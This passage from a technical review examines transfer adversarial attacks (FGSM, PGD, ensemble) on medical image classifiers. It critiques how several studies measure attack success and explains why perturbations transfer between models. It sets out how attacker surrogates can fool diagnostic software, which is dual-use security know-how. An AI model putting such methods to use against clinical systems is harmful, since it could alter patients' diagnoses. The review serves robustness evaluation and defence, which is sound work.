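The X-ray model has lost all ability to rank the images, even though it seems to keep almost two thirds of its performance. The last model keeps nearly all of its performance, but it had little to begin with. Its stability is still a real result, since an attack could have reversed the ranking and driven the AUC towards 0, as happened to other fundus models in the same study. But an AUC of 0.61 is too low for screening, so the model's resistance is weak evidence of how a model that a clinic might buy would respond to an attack.

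The 0.44 in the second row is an average across two architectures and two attacks, and the separate AUCs range from 0.29 to 0.53 in the supplement to Bortsova and colleagues' paper.

### X-rays with several findings

A chest X-ray can show several conditions at once, so many X-ray classifiers return a separate score for each finding. The success rate of an attack then depends on what counts as an error. If a model checks for 14 findings and an attack flips one of them on every image, the success rate is 100% per image but about 7% per finding.

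Strict counting, which treats an image as misclassified if any finding is wrong, also produces errors before any attack. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on each of the 14 findings, and its mistakes are independent. It gets all 14 right on only $0.95^{14}$, or 49%, of unaltered images, so a study that counts this way would start from an apparent success rate of 51%.

The correct answers are also less certain. Ghamizi and colleagues point out that the CheXpert collection marks some findings as uncertain and radiologists disagree about others. They also think errors should not all count equally. Infiltration and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) often appear together, so confusing them may do less harm than confusing infiltration with pneumothorax, which rarely accompanies it.

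As an alternative, Ghamizi and colleagues propose a top-$k$ accuracy, which compares the $k$ highest-scoring findings with the top $k$ true labels and takes the share that match. They tested six DenseNet-121 models, each trained on a different X-ray collection or mixture, with PGD at a budget of 1/255. Every model served both as a surrogate and as a target, on images from the NIH collection. The choice of $k$ almost inverted part of the ranking:

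| Target's training data | Mean top-1 accuracy under attack | Rank | Mean top-3 accuracy under attack | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 15.4% | 1st | 21.6% | 5th |
| Three collections combined | 2.8% | 5th | 35.6% | 1st |
| CheXpert | 1.4% | 6th | 6.2% | 6th |

The measure is awkward for NIH images, which have at most three annotated diseases and often fewer. Because the labels are yes-or-no, the "top three" for an image that shows one disease must include two absent findings, which the software's tie-breaking rule presumably selects.

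Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that earlier claims of 100% success are far from true. However, their results may reflect the models' ordinary errors more than the attacks. The CheXpert-trained target had a top-1 accuracy between 1.31% and 1.62% whichever model supplied the perturbation, including itself. The target trained on the combined data had a top-1 accuracy of 4.78% under its own white-box attack and only 2.25% to 2.53% under transfer attacks. The white-box result fails a sanity check that Bortsova and colleagues take from Carlini and colleagues, that an attack adapted to the target should do at least as well as any other. The table of transfer results has no row for unaltered images, so it does not show how low the accuracy was before the attacks.

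### Random noise of the same size

Any sufficiently large disturbance can lower a model's performance, even a random one, so a transfer rate can include errors from plain image damage that would occur without a surrogate. Bortsova and colleagues measured this damage by randomly shuffling the values of each adversarial perturbation across the pixels. The shuffled version contains the same values, so it uses the same budget, but it no longer follows the surrogate's gradient. They preferred shuffling to Gaussian noise because it guarantees an equal amount of perturbation.

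At the main budget of $\epsilon = 0.02$, the shuffled-noise control had almost no effect. Transferred FGSM lowered the mean AUC on fundus photographs from 0.86 to 0.44, while its shuffled version lowered it to 0.85. On microscope images of lymph nodes, shuffled noise left the mean AUC at 0.87 at every budget tested.

Larger budgets changed the result for fundus photographs. In the supplement by Bortsova and colleagues, transferred FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.06$ reduced the AUC of a DenseNet-121 from 0.84 to 0.32, and the shuffled noise alone reduced it to 0.66. About a third of the fall (0.18 out of 0.52) therefore did not depend on knowledge of any model. Shuffled PGD noise at the same limit reduced the AUC only to 0.82, probably because FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget, while many of PGD's changes are smaller.

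Shuffling is an imperfect control because it breaks up any smooth areas or edges in the perturbation and leaves fine speckle. Some of the remaining difference could therefore come from the spatial pattern rather than its match to the image. Adding a perturbation computed for one image to a different image would preserve the pattern and make a useful second control.

### Success rates that ignore the budget

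Clean errors may explain some puzzling recent results. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest transfer experiments on medical images. It went online in April 2026 as a preprint, without peer review.

The experiment used four datasets: PathMNIST (tissue slides, nine classes), DermaMNIST (skin lesions, seven classes), RetinaMNIST (retinal disease, five classes) and CheXpert (chest X-rays, 14 findings). Four of the models (VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3) were convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring regions of an image. The other three (ViT-B/16, DeiT and Swin) were vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and learn how much each patch should influence the others.

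Curl and colleagues attacked these models with seven methods, including FGSM and PGD, at budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. They paired every convolutional surrogate with every convolutional target and did the same for transformers, but never transferred attacks between the two families. That makes 16 convolutional pairs and 9 transformer pairs, and 25 pairs × 4 collections × 7 attacks × 5 budgets = 3,500 configurations.

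| Range of mean success across the four collections | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 79.6% to 99.5% | 52.8% to 95.4% |
| Vision transformers | 99.5% or more | 84.5% to 100% |

Raising the perturbation budget 16-fold barely changed transfer success, which went from 75.5% to 79.0% for convolutional networks and stayed between 91.4% and 92.8% for transformers. Curl and colleagues infer that success rate and perturbation size measure largely separate things, and that a success rate alone is a poor guide to risk.

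Curl and colleagues' description of their methods suggests another explanation. They used models with weights pretrained on ImageNet and state that they evaluated them "without fine-tuning". An ImageNet network has no output for skin lesions or tissue types. If the researchers gave it a new, untrained output layer, it would do little better than guess. Evenly spread guesses would be wrong on 80% of images when there are five classes, 86% when there are seven and 89% when there are nine. An untrained layer might give most images the same label, so the real error could be well above or below these values.

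Curl and colleagues also define success as the percentage of inputs that the model misclassifies after perturbation, and they attack the entire test set, so every clean error counts as a success. For example, a target with a clean accuracy of 25% would produce exactly the convolutional figures if success on the images it first classified correctly rose from 2% to 16%. That eightfold increase would raise the rate over all images only from 75.5% to 79.0%.

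Ordinary errors would also explain why transfer success rates varied so little with the surrogate or the attack, because such errors depend on the target instead. Attacks on Inception-v3 had rates between 81.2% and 82.4% whichever convolutional network served as surrogate, and attacks on ResNet-50 had rates between 72.0% and 73.5%. The six attacks other than the ensemble, from single-step FGSM to much more elaborate methods, all had mean transfer rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. By contrast, the budget made a large difference to the trained fundus models of Bortsova and colleagues, whose mean AUC under transferred PGD fell from 0.72 to 0.34 as $\epsilon$ rose from 0.01 to 0.06.

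The CheXpert results are harder to interpret because Curl and colleagues don't explain whether one wrong finding is enough for an attack to count as successful. The success rate for transformers was 100% in both white-box and transfer tests, while transfer between convolutional networks had its lowest rate, 52.8%, which they attribute to the multi-label task.

All this is an inference from the text. The phrase "without fine-tuning" may be imprecise, and the researchers may have trained an output layer that they do not describe. In that case the model would make fewer errors on unaltered images, though the definition would still count those errors as successes. The paper does not report accuracy on unaltered images. Curl and colleagues say that their code and data are on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, and a single run without perturbations would show how many such errors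 the model makes.

### When the ensemble includes the target

The seventh attack was an ensemble attack, which combines the gradients of several models to compute one perturbation. Its transfer success rate was by far the highest at 92.3%, compared with 93.4% in the white-box setting. Curl and colleagues take this 1.1-point gap as evidence that combining gradients makes perturbations transfer well.

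The paper describes the ensemble as combining gradients from all surrogate models in the same architectural family, and every target in the experiment was also one of those surrogates. Unless the target was left out of the ensemble each time, the attack on ResNet-50 used ResNet-50's own gradients. That would make it a white-box attack on several models at once, and the 92.3% success rate would not measure transfer.

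The averages are compatible with this reading. If the ensemble contains the whole family, it produces the same altered images whichever model carries the name of surrogate, so each target has the same error rate in both settings. The two averages can still differ, because they weight the families differently. Of the seven pairs in which surrogate and target are the same model, four are convolutional and three are transformers. Of the 18 pairs of different models, 12 are convolutional and six are transformers. With $c$ and $v$ for the mean rates of the two families,

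$$\frac{4c + 3v}{7} = 93.4\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{12c + 6v}{18} = 92.3\% ,$$

which gives $c \approx 88.5\%$ and $v \approx 100\%$. The whole gap could therefore come from the weighting. Two equations with two unknowns nearly always have a solution, so this proves nothing by itself, but the solution might have been an impossible rate well above 100%, and it was not. To measure transfer, the researchers would need to compute a separate ensemble attack for each target from the other members of its family.

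### Counting only images that every model gets right

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues warned that common ways of testing transfer overestimate it, and they used a stricter protocol for everyday photographs. They tested 500 images that every model in the comparison had classified correctly before the attack, so each model's clean error was zero. They also allowed only one surrogate per attack, so that no attack could use an ensemble that included its target.

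Their ordinary PGD attack fooled a ResNet-50 on all 500 images when they computed it on that network. It transferred to three other architectures on an average of 6.2% of images at 16/255 and 2.8% at 4/255. The success rate of the strongest transfer method they tested fell from 71.9% at 16/255 to 14.3% at 4/255. With clean errors excluded, the budget strongly affects the success rate, at least for effective attacks. Photographs and medical images may differ, so the comparison with Curl and colleagues' flat curves of around 80% and 90% is suggestive but not conclusive.

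Wang and colleagues recommend the smaller budget because large perturbations may damage an image enough to confuse any model. They cite a PGD attack that used a different surrogate, a Swin transformer hardened by adversarial training, and averaged 78.5% success at 16/255. Yet the ResNet-50 attack had only 6.2% transfer success at the same budget, so the size of the perturbation can't be the whole reason. The attack on the hardened surrogate may have found directions that fool many models, rather than simply damaging the image. A shuffled-noise control would help separate the two explanations.

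When a study compares many models and keeps only the images that all of them classify correctly, each extra model removes the images it misclassifies. The set shrinks towards images that are easy for every model, and one poor model can change the results for all the others. Using a separate set for each target model avoids this, but the targets are then tested on different images.

Wang and colleagues also divide the transfer success rate by the white-box rate on the same target. This ratio can point the opposite way from the transfer gap. They attacked two hardened classifiers with PGD at 4/255, using the hardened Swin model as the surrogate:

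| Target | White-box | Transfer | Transfer gap | Transfer ÷ white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 42.0% | 13.6% | 28.4 points | 32% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 14.2% | 2.2% | 12.0 points | 15% |

ConvNeXt-B has a smaller gap between the white-box and transfer success rates, but also a lower ratio of transfer to white-box success. The gap is small mainly because the white-box attack had a low success rate too, so neither the gap nor the ratio is informative without the two rates used to calculate it.

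## Why a perturbation works less well on another model

A transfer attack follows the surrogate's gradient, so it raises the target's loss only to the extent that the two models' gradients align. For a single FGSM step, we can calculate how much of the effect remains.

### One step under a linear approximation

Let $g_i$ be the entries of the target's gradient at the original image, one for each pixel value, and let $\hat{g}_i$ be the surrogate's. If the target's loss is roughly linear near the image, a perturbation $\delta$ changes it by

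$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

White-box FGSM sets $\delta_i = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_i)$, which makes every term positive:

$$\Delta L_{\text{white-box}} \approx \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| .$$

Under this approximation, no other perturbation within the budget does better. A transfer attack sets $\delta_i = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\hat{g}_i)$ instead. Where the two signs agree, the term is still $+\epsilon|g_i|$, but where they disagree it is $-\epsilon|g_i|$ and lowers the target's loss. Let $p$ be the share of the total $\sum_i |g_i|$ that lies on pixel values where the signs agree. Then

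$$\Delta L_{\text{transfer}} \approx \epsilon\,\big[p - (1-p)\big]\sum_i |g_i| = (2p-1)\,\Delta L_{\text{white-box}} .$$

Suppose an image has four pixel values with target gradients of 4, −3, 2 and 1, and the surrogate's gradients have the same signs except on the third value. The three matching values account for 8 of the 10 units of gradient magnitude, so $p = 0.8$. The white-box step raises the loss by $10\epsilon$ and the transferred step raises it by $(4 + 3 - 2 + 1)\epsilon = 6\epsilon$, which is $2p - 1 = 0.6$ of the white-box effect.

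A transfer attack needs $1/(2p-1)$ times the white-box budget to raise the loss by the same amount. The table applies this to an image whose prediction a white-box step can flip at 0.5/255. The numbers are illustrative and were not measured on any medical model.

| Gradient-weighted agreement, p | Effect compared with white-box | Budget needed by transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.5/255 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 1/255 |
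| 0.6 | 20% | 2.5/255 |
| 0.55 | 10% | 5/255 |
| 0.5 | 0% | no budget is enough |

Below 0.5, the transferred step lowers the target's loss and can even correct a mistake.

If $p$ were the same for every image, the transfer success rate at one budget would equal the white-box rate at a smaller one:

$$S_{\text{transfer}}(\epsilon) = S_{\text{white-box}}\big((2p-1)\,\epsilon\big) .$$

The transfer gap would then be small at tiny budgets, where both white-box and transfer attacks fail, and at large ones, where both succeed, but wider in between. Ma and colleagues' white-box attacks needed so little perturbation that even a badly matched surrogate might do well at the larger budgets other studies allow.

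An agreement of $p = 0.55$ is far from chance for an image with hundreds of thousands of pixel values. If the surrogate's signs were random and all the target's gradient entries were equally large, $2p - 1$ would average zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. For the 786,432 numbers in the fundus photograph, the standard deviation is about 0.001, so a value of 0.1 is almost 90 standard deviations from chance. The real spread is wider because neighbouring pixels often have the same sign. Shuffling the noise brings $p$ back to about 0.5, which explains why shuffled noise did so little at the main budget used by Bortsova and colleagues.

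### Where the approximation fails

A network's gradient changes as the image moves away from the original. An image altered by 5/255 is ten times as far from the original as one altered by 0.5/255, and the gradient there may be quite different. The formula is therefore least reliable when $p$ is low, because it then gives a large budget.

It also leaves out the limits of the intensity scale. An attacker cannot darken a pixel that is already black, and X-rays and fundus photographs often have black borders.

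An average $p$ can mislead too. If half the images have $p = 0.5$ and the other half $p = 0.6$, the attack never succeeds on the first half and needs five times the white-box budget on the second. The average, 0.55, would suggest ten times the budget, which is wrong for every image.

Finally, a transfer attack sometimes beats a white-box attack, which the formula does not allow. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) saw this when they tampered with training data, and they cite an earlier report of the same result for altered test inputs. They attribute it to the target's own gradient, which can lead the attack to a poor local maximum of the loss, while a smoother surrogate leads it past that maximum.

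### Gradient alignment and the size of the gradient

Demontis and colleagues derive the same kind of result for a different budget, one that limits the overall length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared entries, or ℓ2 norm). If $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients, then

$$\Delta L_{\text{transfer}} \approx \epsilon\,\|g\|_2 \cos\theta , \qquad \Delta L_{\text{white-box}} \approx \epsilon\,\|g\|_2 .$$

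The cosine is their measure of gradient alignment and has the same role as $2p - 1$ for FGSM. The length of the target's gradient, $\|g\|_2$, appears in both expressions. When this gradient is small, white-box and transfer attacks both have less effect, and the difference between them is also smaller.

Demontis and colleagues' third factor is the surrogate's complexity, meaning how closely its learning algorithm can fit the training data. A complex surrogate's loss may change a great deal when it is retrained on a new sample of the same kind of data. They measure this as the variance of the loss across retrained surrogates. When the variance is high, the attack may be climbing a peak in the surrogate's loss that doesn't exist in the target's.

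The experiments testing these ideas used handwritten eights and nines, with 5,900 images to train each target and 5,900 different ones to train each surrogate. The models included linear classifiers, random forests and small neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 units each. Each learning algorithm had a high-complexity version and a low-complexity version with stronger regularization, which discourages a close fit to the training data. Every experiment was repeated ten times.

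Low-complexity targets had smaller gradients and were harder to attack, and low-complexity surrogates gave better transfer. The p-value was below 0.01 for every algorithm tested in this way, which requires the same result in all ten repetitions under the two-sided binomial test used. Gradient alignment correlated with the ratio of transfer error to white-box error, and surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well. A second experiment, on Android malware, gave similar results.

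The experiment supports all three factors, but its networks were much smaller than a ResNet-50. Demontis and colleagues also warn that gradient size and loss variance are comparable only between models trained with the same algorithm, so neither measure can be used to rank a convolutional network against a transformer.

### Distances between decision boundaries

A model's decision boundary is the set of images at which its label changes. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how far apart two models' boundaries are. From an image $x$, they move in a direction $d$ until model $f$ changes its label, and call the distance travelled the minimum distance:

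$$\text{MinDist}_d(f, x) = \min\{\,t > 0 : f(x + t\,d) \neq f(x)\,\} .$$

The inter-boundary distance is the difference between two models along the same line:

$$\text{InterDist}_d(f_1, f_2, x) = \big|\text{MinDist}_d(f_1, x) - \text{MinDist}_d(f_2, x)\big| .$$

For two neural networks trained on handwritten digits, the average minimum distance in the adversarial direction was 1.64 in ℓ2 norm, and the average inter-boundary distance was 0.32. On average, an attacker therefore had to go only about 20% further than the surrogate's boundary to be sure of crossing the target's. When the target had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), the inter-boundary distance rose to 0.63, bringing the total to 2.27, still well below the attack's budget of 5. These are averages of absolute differences, so they don't give the share of images that transfer.

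The smallest perturbation that fools a surrogate often fails on the target, whose decision boundary may lie slightly further out. In *FlyHack* (2026), which tested models of the fly's visual system, perturbations just large enough to fool their source model transferred to other models 15% of the time, compared with 61% at a fixed, larger budget.

Extra budget also gives the attacker more directions to choose from. A result by Tramèr and colleagues implies that, under a linear approximation, a budget $k$ times the minimum allows about $k^2$ mutually perpendicular perturbations that all succeed. For fully connected networks that classify digits, they found an average of 44 such perturbations per image, of which 25 transferred. For convolutional networks, which are closer to those used in medical imaging, they found 15, of which two transferred.

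Some of the weaknesses that models share come directly from the data. Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of threes and sevens along the difference between the average three and the average seven, which requires no surrogate model. This lowered a fully connected network's accuracy from 99.3% to 43% and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%.

They also built a case in which transfer fails. A linear model and a quadratic model both told threes from sevens with over 98% accuracy, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then added an artificial clue to two central pixels, which had opposite signs in every three and matching signs in every seven. Only the quadratic model could use this clue. Both models remained easy to fool, but neither model's perturbations worked on the other. Hypothetically, something similar could happen with two X-ray classifiers if one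 relied on a hospital's printed marker and the other on the lungs.

### Newer tests of the alignment account

Later work on photographs has mostly confirmed that alignment and smoothness matter, but neither predicts transfer reliably by itself. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports a regression in which gradient similarity and curvature were both highly significant predictors of the target's accuracy under attack. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) describes a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity. Adversarial training makes a surrogate smoother, which helps transfer, but too much of it makes the surrogate's gradients less like those of ordinary targets.

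Attacks can transfer much better when they are made on an adversarially trained surrogate. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, ran the same iterative attack at 16/255 on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on an adversarially trained surrogate. Across four ordinary targets with other architectures, average transfer success was 44.0% from the ordinary ResNet-50 and 76.0% from the adversarially trained surrogate. Both rates cover all images, including those the targets misclassify without an attack, but the targets and images were the same for both surrogates, so these errors cannot explain the difference.

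*Defense That Attacks* (2025) suggests that transfer depends on which image features a perturbation targets. Its maps of the pixels that most influenced each model's output show that adversarially trained models relied more on meaningful parts of the object, while ordinary models relied more on local texture. A perturbation aimed at the object should therefore fool more models. The maps are suggestive, but they don't show that this difference causes the better transfer.

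Wang and colleagues compared maps of the image regions where each model remains sensitive to attack. Unless both models had undergone adversarial training, their maps had near-zero similarity and attacks transferred weakly between them. Between adversarially trained models, plain PGD transferred about as well as the strongest purpose-built method they tested. Jiang and Chen's 76.0% transfer result seems to conflict with the finding of weak transfer between other models, because their targets were ordinary models. The perturbation budget may account for some of the difference. If the similarity between two models' maps is slightly above zero, a small budget gives little transfer and a large one can give a lot.

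The *FlyHack* results fit the gradient-alignment explanation less well. Among small convolutional networks of the same size, half the perturbations transferred at the fixed budget, although the average cosine between the networks' gradients was −0.076. A negative cosine should have made the attack counterproductive. The result is based on only 24 yes-or-no outcomes, and the cosine is an average over several conditions. Still, alignment at the original image evidently doesn't account for everything that affects transfer at larger budgets.

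Broader measures of similarity are not clearly better. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared the internal activity of many convolutional networks and found similarity scores ranging only from 0.32 to 0.57. They could predict transfer success with over 90% accuracy for some attacks, but the results varied between subsets of the data. When scores are this close together, a general measure can do little to explain large differences in transfer.

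The importance of having a surrogate like the target also varies. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports an experiment that removed one type of model at a time from a set of surrogates and then attacked targets of that type. Attack success was 1.2% to 32.5% lower than with a diverse set, depending on the type.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical analysis of two networks that produce identical outputs for every input but represent the images differently inside. Any change to the image has exactly the same effect on both networks' outputs. A change made directly to one network's internal values may have no effect when applied to the other, and its expected effect there is zero if a random rotation relates the two representations.

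Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet-18 networks on small colour photographs, changing only the random seed. Perturbations of the images succeeded about as often on new networks as on those used to compute them, or slightly less often, while perturbations of the networks' internal values mostly failed to transfer. They report that a larger budget strengthened the attack on the source networks without improving transfer, contrary to the linear formula. However, their smallest budget was 0.25, which on a scale from 0 to 1 would be about 64/255, far too large for the linear approximation.

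### Overfitting to the surrogate

PGD normally beats FGSM on the surrogate, the model that supplies the gradient, but it can transfer less well to other models. The usual explanation is that the attack overfits the surrogate, much as a model can overfit its training data.

One can think of the surrogate's loss as having a part that it shares with the target and a part that is specific to the surrogate. The first step raises both. As the attack continues, the changes to many of the pixels that matter to the shared part reach the limit $\epsilon$. Later steps can still raise the surrogate's loss by changing other pixels in ways that raise the part specific to the surrogate. On average, these changes don't help against the target, and some undo changes that would have helped. White-box success therefore rises while $p$, the agreement with the target's gradient, falls.

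PGD with enough steps can end at a different image from FGSM only if the surrogate's loss is curved, because the gradient of a perfectly linear loss never changes.

In the standard demonstration, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) computed attacks on an Inception-v3 network with one to ten iterations and tested the images on three other networks. The basic iterative attack gradually became less successful on the other networks as the number of iterations grew. A version with momentum, explained in the section on stronger attacks, kept most of its success.

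Even surrogates with the same design differ from one another. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), researchers retrained a surrogate from different random starting weights and estimated how well examples from each version would transfer to 100 target models. The two versions agreed on about 80% of the examples, but mostly on those that did not transfer. Among the others, agreement was only 14% for targeted attacks and 27% for untargeted ones.

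The later layers of a network may be a major source of such peculiarities. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that early and middle layers represent the images and the task, while the last layers adapt that information to one model. Their targeted PGD attack on the output of a DenseNet-121 caused errors on 23.1% of images when tested on a VGG-19. The simplest version of their own attack, which changes the image to alter a middle layer's values instead, caused errors on 64.9%. This does not contradict Gupta and colleagues, who altered the internal values directly rather than through the image.

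A comparison between FGSM and PGD at a single setting can't show that iteration itself harms transfer. Researchers often set the step size to $\epsilon/T$ for $T$ iterations. With ten iterations, a pixel value then reaches the limit only if all ten steps move it in the same direction, so the finished perturbation is usually smaller overall than FGSM's. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) separates step size from the number of iterations and reports that the iterative attack transfers better than FGSM if it runs for long enough. The overall size of the perturbation explains only part of this. *Seeking Flat Minima*, however, reports that attacks with momentum do not benefit from more iterations and can get worse.

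### What researchers have tested on medical models

The reversal between FGSM and PGD also occurs in medical imaging. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (Malik, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reports it in networks that outline organs in 3D scans. The researchers suggest overfitting as the cause but did not isolate it, and outlining an organ is a different task from classifying an image. Finlayson and colleagues' PGD attack transferred for most images on all three of their tasks, so 20 iterations do not always prevent transfer between medical classifiers.

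The measurements of boundary distance, gradient alignment and surrogate complexity described above come from digits, malware, photographs and fly-vision models. The next section covers Bortsova and colleagues' experiments on shared architecture and training data. Those experiments are indirectly relevant to the gradient alignment explanation, because models with the same architecture and training data probably have more similar gradients.

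The formula with $2p - 1$ applies to any model with a gradient, medical or not, but $p$ depends on the pair of models and the image. A developer can measure $p$ by training a plausible surrogate and computing one gradient per image on each model, but an outside attacker can't do this without the target's weights.

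## What the attacker's model shares with the target

Bortsova and colleagues found that every earlier study they knew of on transfer attacks in medical imaging had trained the attacker's surrogate model on the same data as the target. An outsider attacking a hospital's software could rarely do this. Their own 2021 study in *Medical Image Analysis* varied three things the two models can share: initial weights, training images and architecture.

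### Tasks, data splits and attacks

The study covers three tasks. The first is detecting referable diabetic retinopathy in fundus photographs. The second uses ChestX-Ray14, a public collection of chest X-rays labeled for 14 findings. The third is detecting metastatic cancer in PatchCamelyon, a collection of small patches from microscope images of lymph nodes.

For each task, the researchers randomly divided the training images into two halves, d1 and d2, with no patient in both. They then drew two smaller sets, d2/2 (half of d2) and d1/10 (a tenth of d1).

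| Approximate number of images | Fundus photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph node patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 39,000 | 44,000 | 147,000 |
| d2 | 39,000 | 43,000 | 147,000 |
| d2/2 | 20,000 | 24,000 | 74,000 |
| d1/10 | 3,900 | 4,000 | 14,900 |
| Test images | 10,600 | 25,600 | 32,800 |

The target was always trained on d1 or d1/10. A surrogate trained on d1 represents an attacker who can get the target's training data, perhaps because it is public. A surrogate trained on d2 represents an attacker who has other images from the same source.

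The attacks were FGSM and PGD without queries, with $\epsilon = 0.02$ (2.55/255) in all but the budget experiment. The models used two convolutional architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. Unless otherwise noted, each AUC under attack in this section averages four results, from two attacks on each of two targets. The X-ray figures are also averages over the findings.

None of the experiments includes a white-box attack, so the paper doesn't report a transfer gap, but its tables put an upper bound on it. Because the clean AUC cancels out, the gap in AUC is the AUC under the transfer attack minus the AUC under the white-box attack. AUC can't fall below 0, so the gap can't be larger than the AUC under the transfer attack. The gap would equal that AUC if a white-box attack reversed the ranking completely, as Finlayson and colleagues' attack did on all three of their tasks.

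### Starting weights

Bortsova and colleagues trained four copies of each architecture on d1, two pretrained on ImageNet and two starting from random weights. They tested every combination of target and surrogate.

| Architecture | Target's start | Surrogate's start | Fundus photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph node patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ImageNet | – | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
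| No attack | Random | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same | Random | Random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | Random | ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Same | ImageNet | Random | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Different | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different | Random | Random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Random | ImageNet | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
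| Different | ImageNet | Random | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Starting weights made the biggest difference for fundus photographs. When the attacker's model and the target shared an architecture, the attack lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.00 if both models were pretrained, and from 0.86 to 0.44 if both started from random weights. The effect was weaker for chest X-rays, and it persisted on both tasks when the architectures differed.

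Attacks on the fundus networks worked better when the surrogate and target had the same type of initialization. Attacks built on a randomly initialized surrogate of the same architecture left a pretrained target with an AUC of 0.80 but reduced a randomly initialized target to 0.44, so pretraining did not make the networks easier to attack in general. Matching the initialization mattered more than matching the architecture, since a pretrained surrogate with a different architecture reduced the pretrained target's AUC to 0.24. An attacker would probably use a pretrained surrogate because ImageNet weights are free to download.

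On the lymph node patches the pattern was reversed, and attacks transferred better between randomly initialized models than between pretrained ones. When the attacker's model and the target had the same architecture, the target's AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.41 if both were randomly initialized, but only to 0.61 if both were pretrained.

Bortsova and colleagues noticed that pretraining increased transfer more where it also improved performance more on unaltered images. It raised the AUC on those images by 0.08 for fundus photographs, by 0.03 for X-rays and not at all for lymph node patches. They suggest that pretraining brings the decision boundaries of two models closer together, and they give two possible reasons. Two pretrained networks of the same architecture start from identical weights, whereas the randomly initialized networks each started from different weights. Pretrained networks may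 also keep some of the features they learned from ImageNet. Identical weights can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining also helped transfer between an Inception-v3 and a DenseNet-121, which have no weights in common.

The explanation is plausible, but a correlation across three tasks is weak evidence for it. A useful control would give two networks the same random starting weights. If attacks transferred almost perfectly between them too, sharing starting weights would matter more than anything learned from ImageNet.

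It is also unclear whether adversarial pretraining would help. Bortsova and colleagues cite work by Hendrycks and colleagues in which networks pretrained on adversarial examples, then adversarially trained on the final task, were more robust to white-box attacks. But if any shared pretraining makes two models more alike, adversarial pretraining could also make transfer attacks easier for an attacker who starts from the same weights.

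These results help explain why attacks transferred so much better in Finlayson and colleagues' study than in Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues'. Only Finlayson's team used pretrained networks, so differences in starting weights may account for some of the apparent effect of architecture. In the table above, the X-ray result closest to Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' set-up is an AUC of 0.64, down from 0.75.

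### Training images and architecture

In the next experiment, Bortsova and colleagues used only randomly initialized networks. They trained the target on d1 and the surrogate on d1, d2 or d2/2.

| Surrogate's architecture | Surrogate's training images | Fundus photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph node patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | The target's own (d1) | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
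| Same | Other images, same number (d2) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same | Other images, half the number (d2/2) | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different | The target's own (d1) | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Other images, same number (d2) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different | Other images, half the number (d2/2) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

With the same architecture, switching the surrogate's training data from d1 to d2 raised the target's AUC under attack by 0.12 for fundus photographs, 0.08 for X-rays and 0.26 for lymph node patches. Changing only the architecture raised it by 0.11, 0.16 and 0.30, respectively. The two changes weakened the attack about equally for fundus photographs, but changing the architecture weakened it more for X-rays and lymph node patches.

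The effects of different architectures and different data add up only for fundus photographs. Once the architectures differed, switching from d1 to d2 raised the AUC by a further 0.11 for fundus photographs, but by just 0.01 for X-rays and 0.03 for lymph node patches. The attack is weakest when both differ, and in that sense the paper's abstract is right to describe a difference in architecture as amplifying the effect of different data. However, the separate effect of the data gets smaller when the architectures differ. The AUC also had less room to rise, since the X-ray target under attack from a different architecture was already within 0.11 of its clean AUC.

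The fundus target's AUC under attack rose from 0.44 to 0.56 when the surrogate learned from other images, but both values are too low for a screening program. With the chance correction from the section on success rates, an AUC of 0.56 means the target kept 17% of its original ability to rank the images. The lymph node target, with an AUC of 0.67, kept 46%. The fundus target kept most of its ranking ability (83%, with an AUC of 0.80) only when the surrogate had a different architecture and learned from half as many images, none of them used to train the target.

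Even that result doesn't give the share of patients whose diagnosis the attacker could change, because the paper reports no attack success rates.

#### Exceptions behind the averages

Bortsova and colleagues write that a surrogate trained on other images was substantially less effective for both architectures and both attacks. Their supplement has an exception. These are the separate fundus results when target and surrogate had the same architecture:

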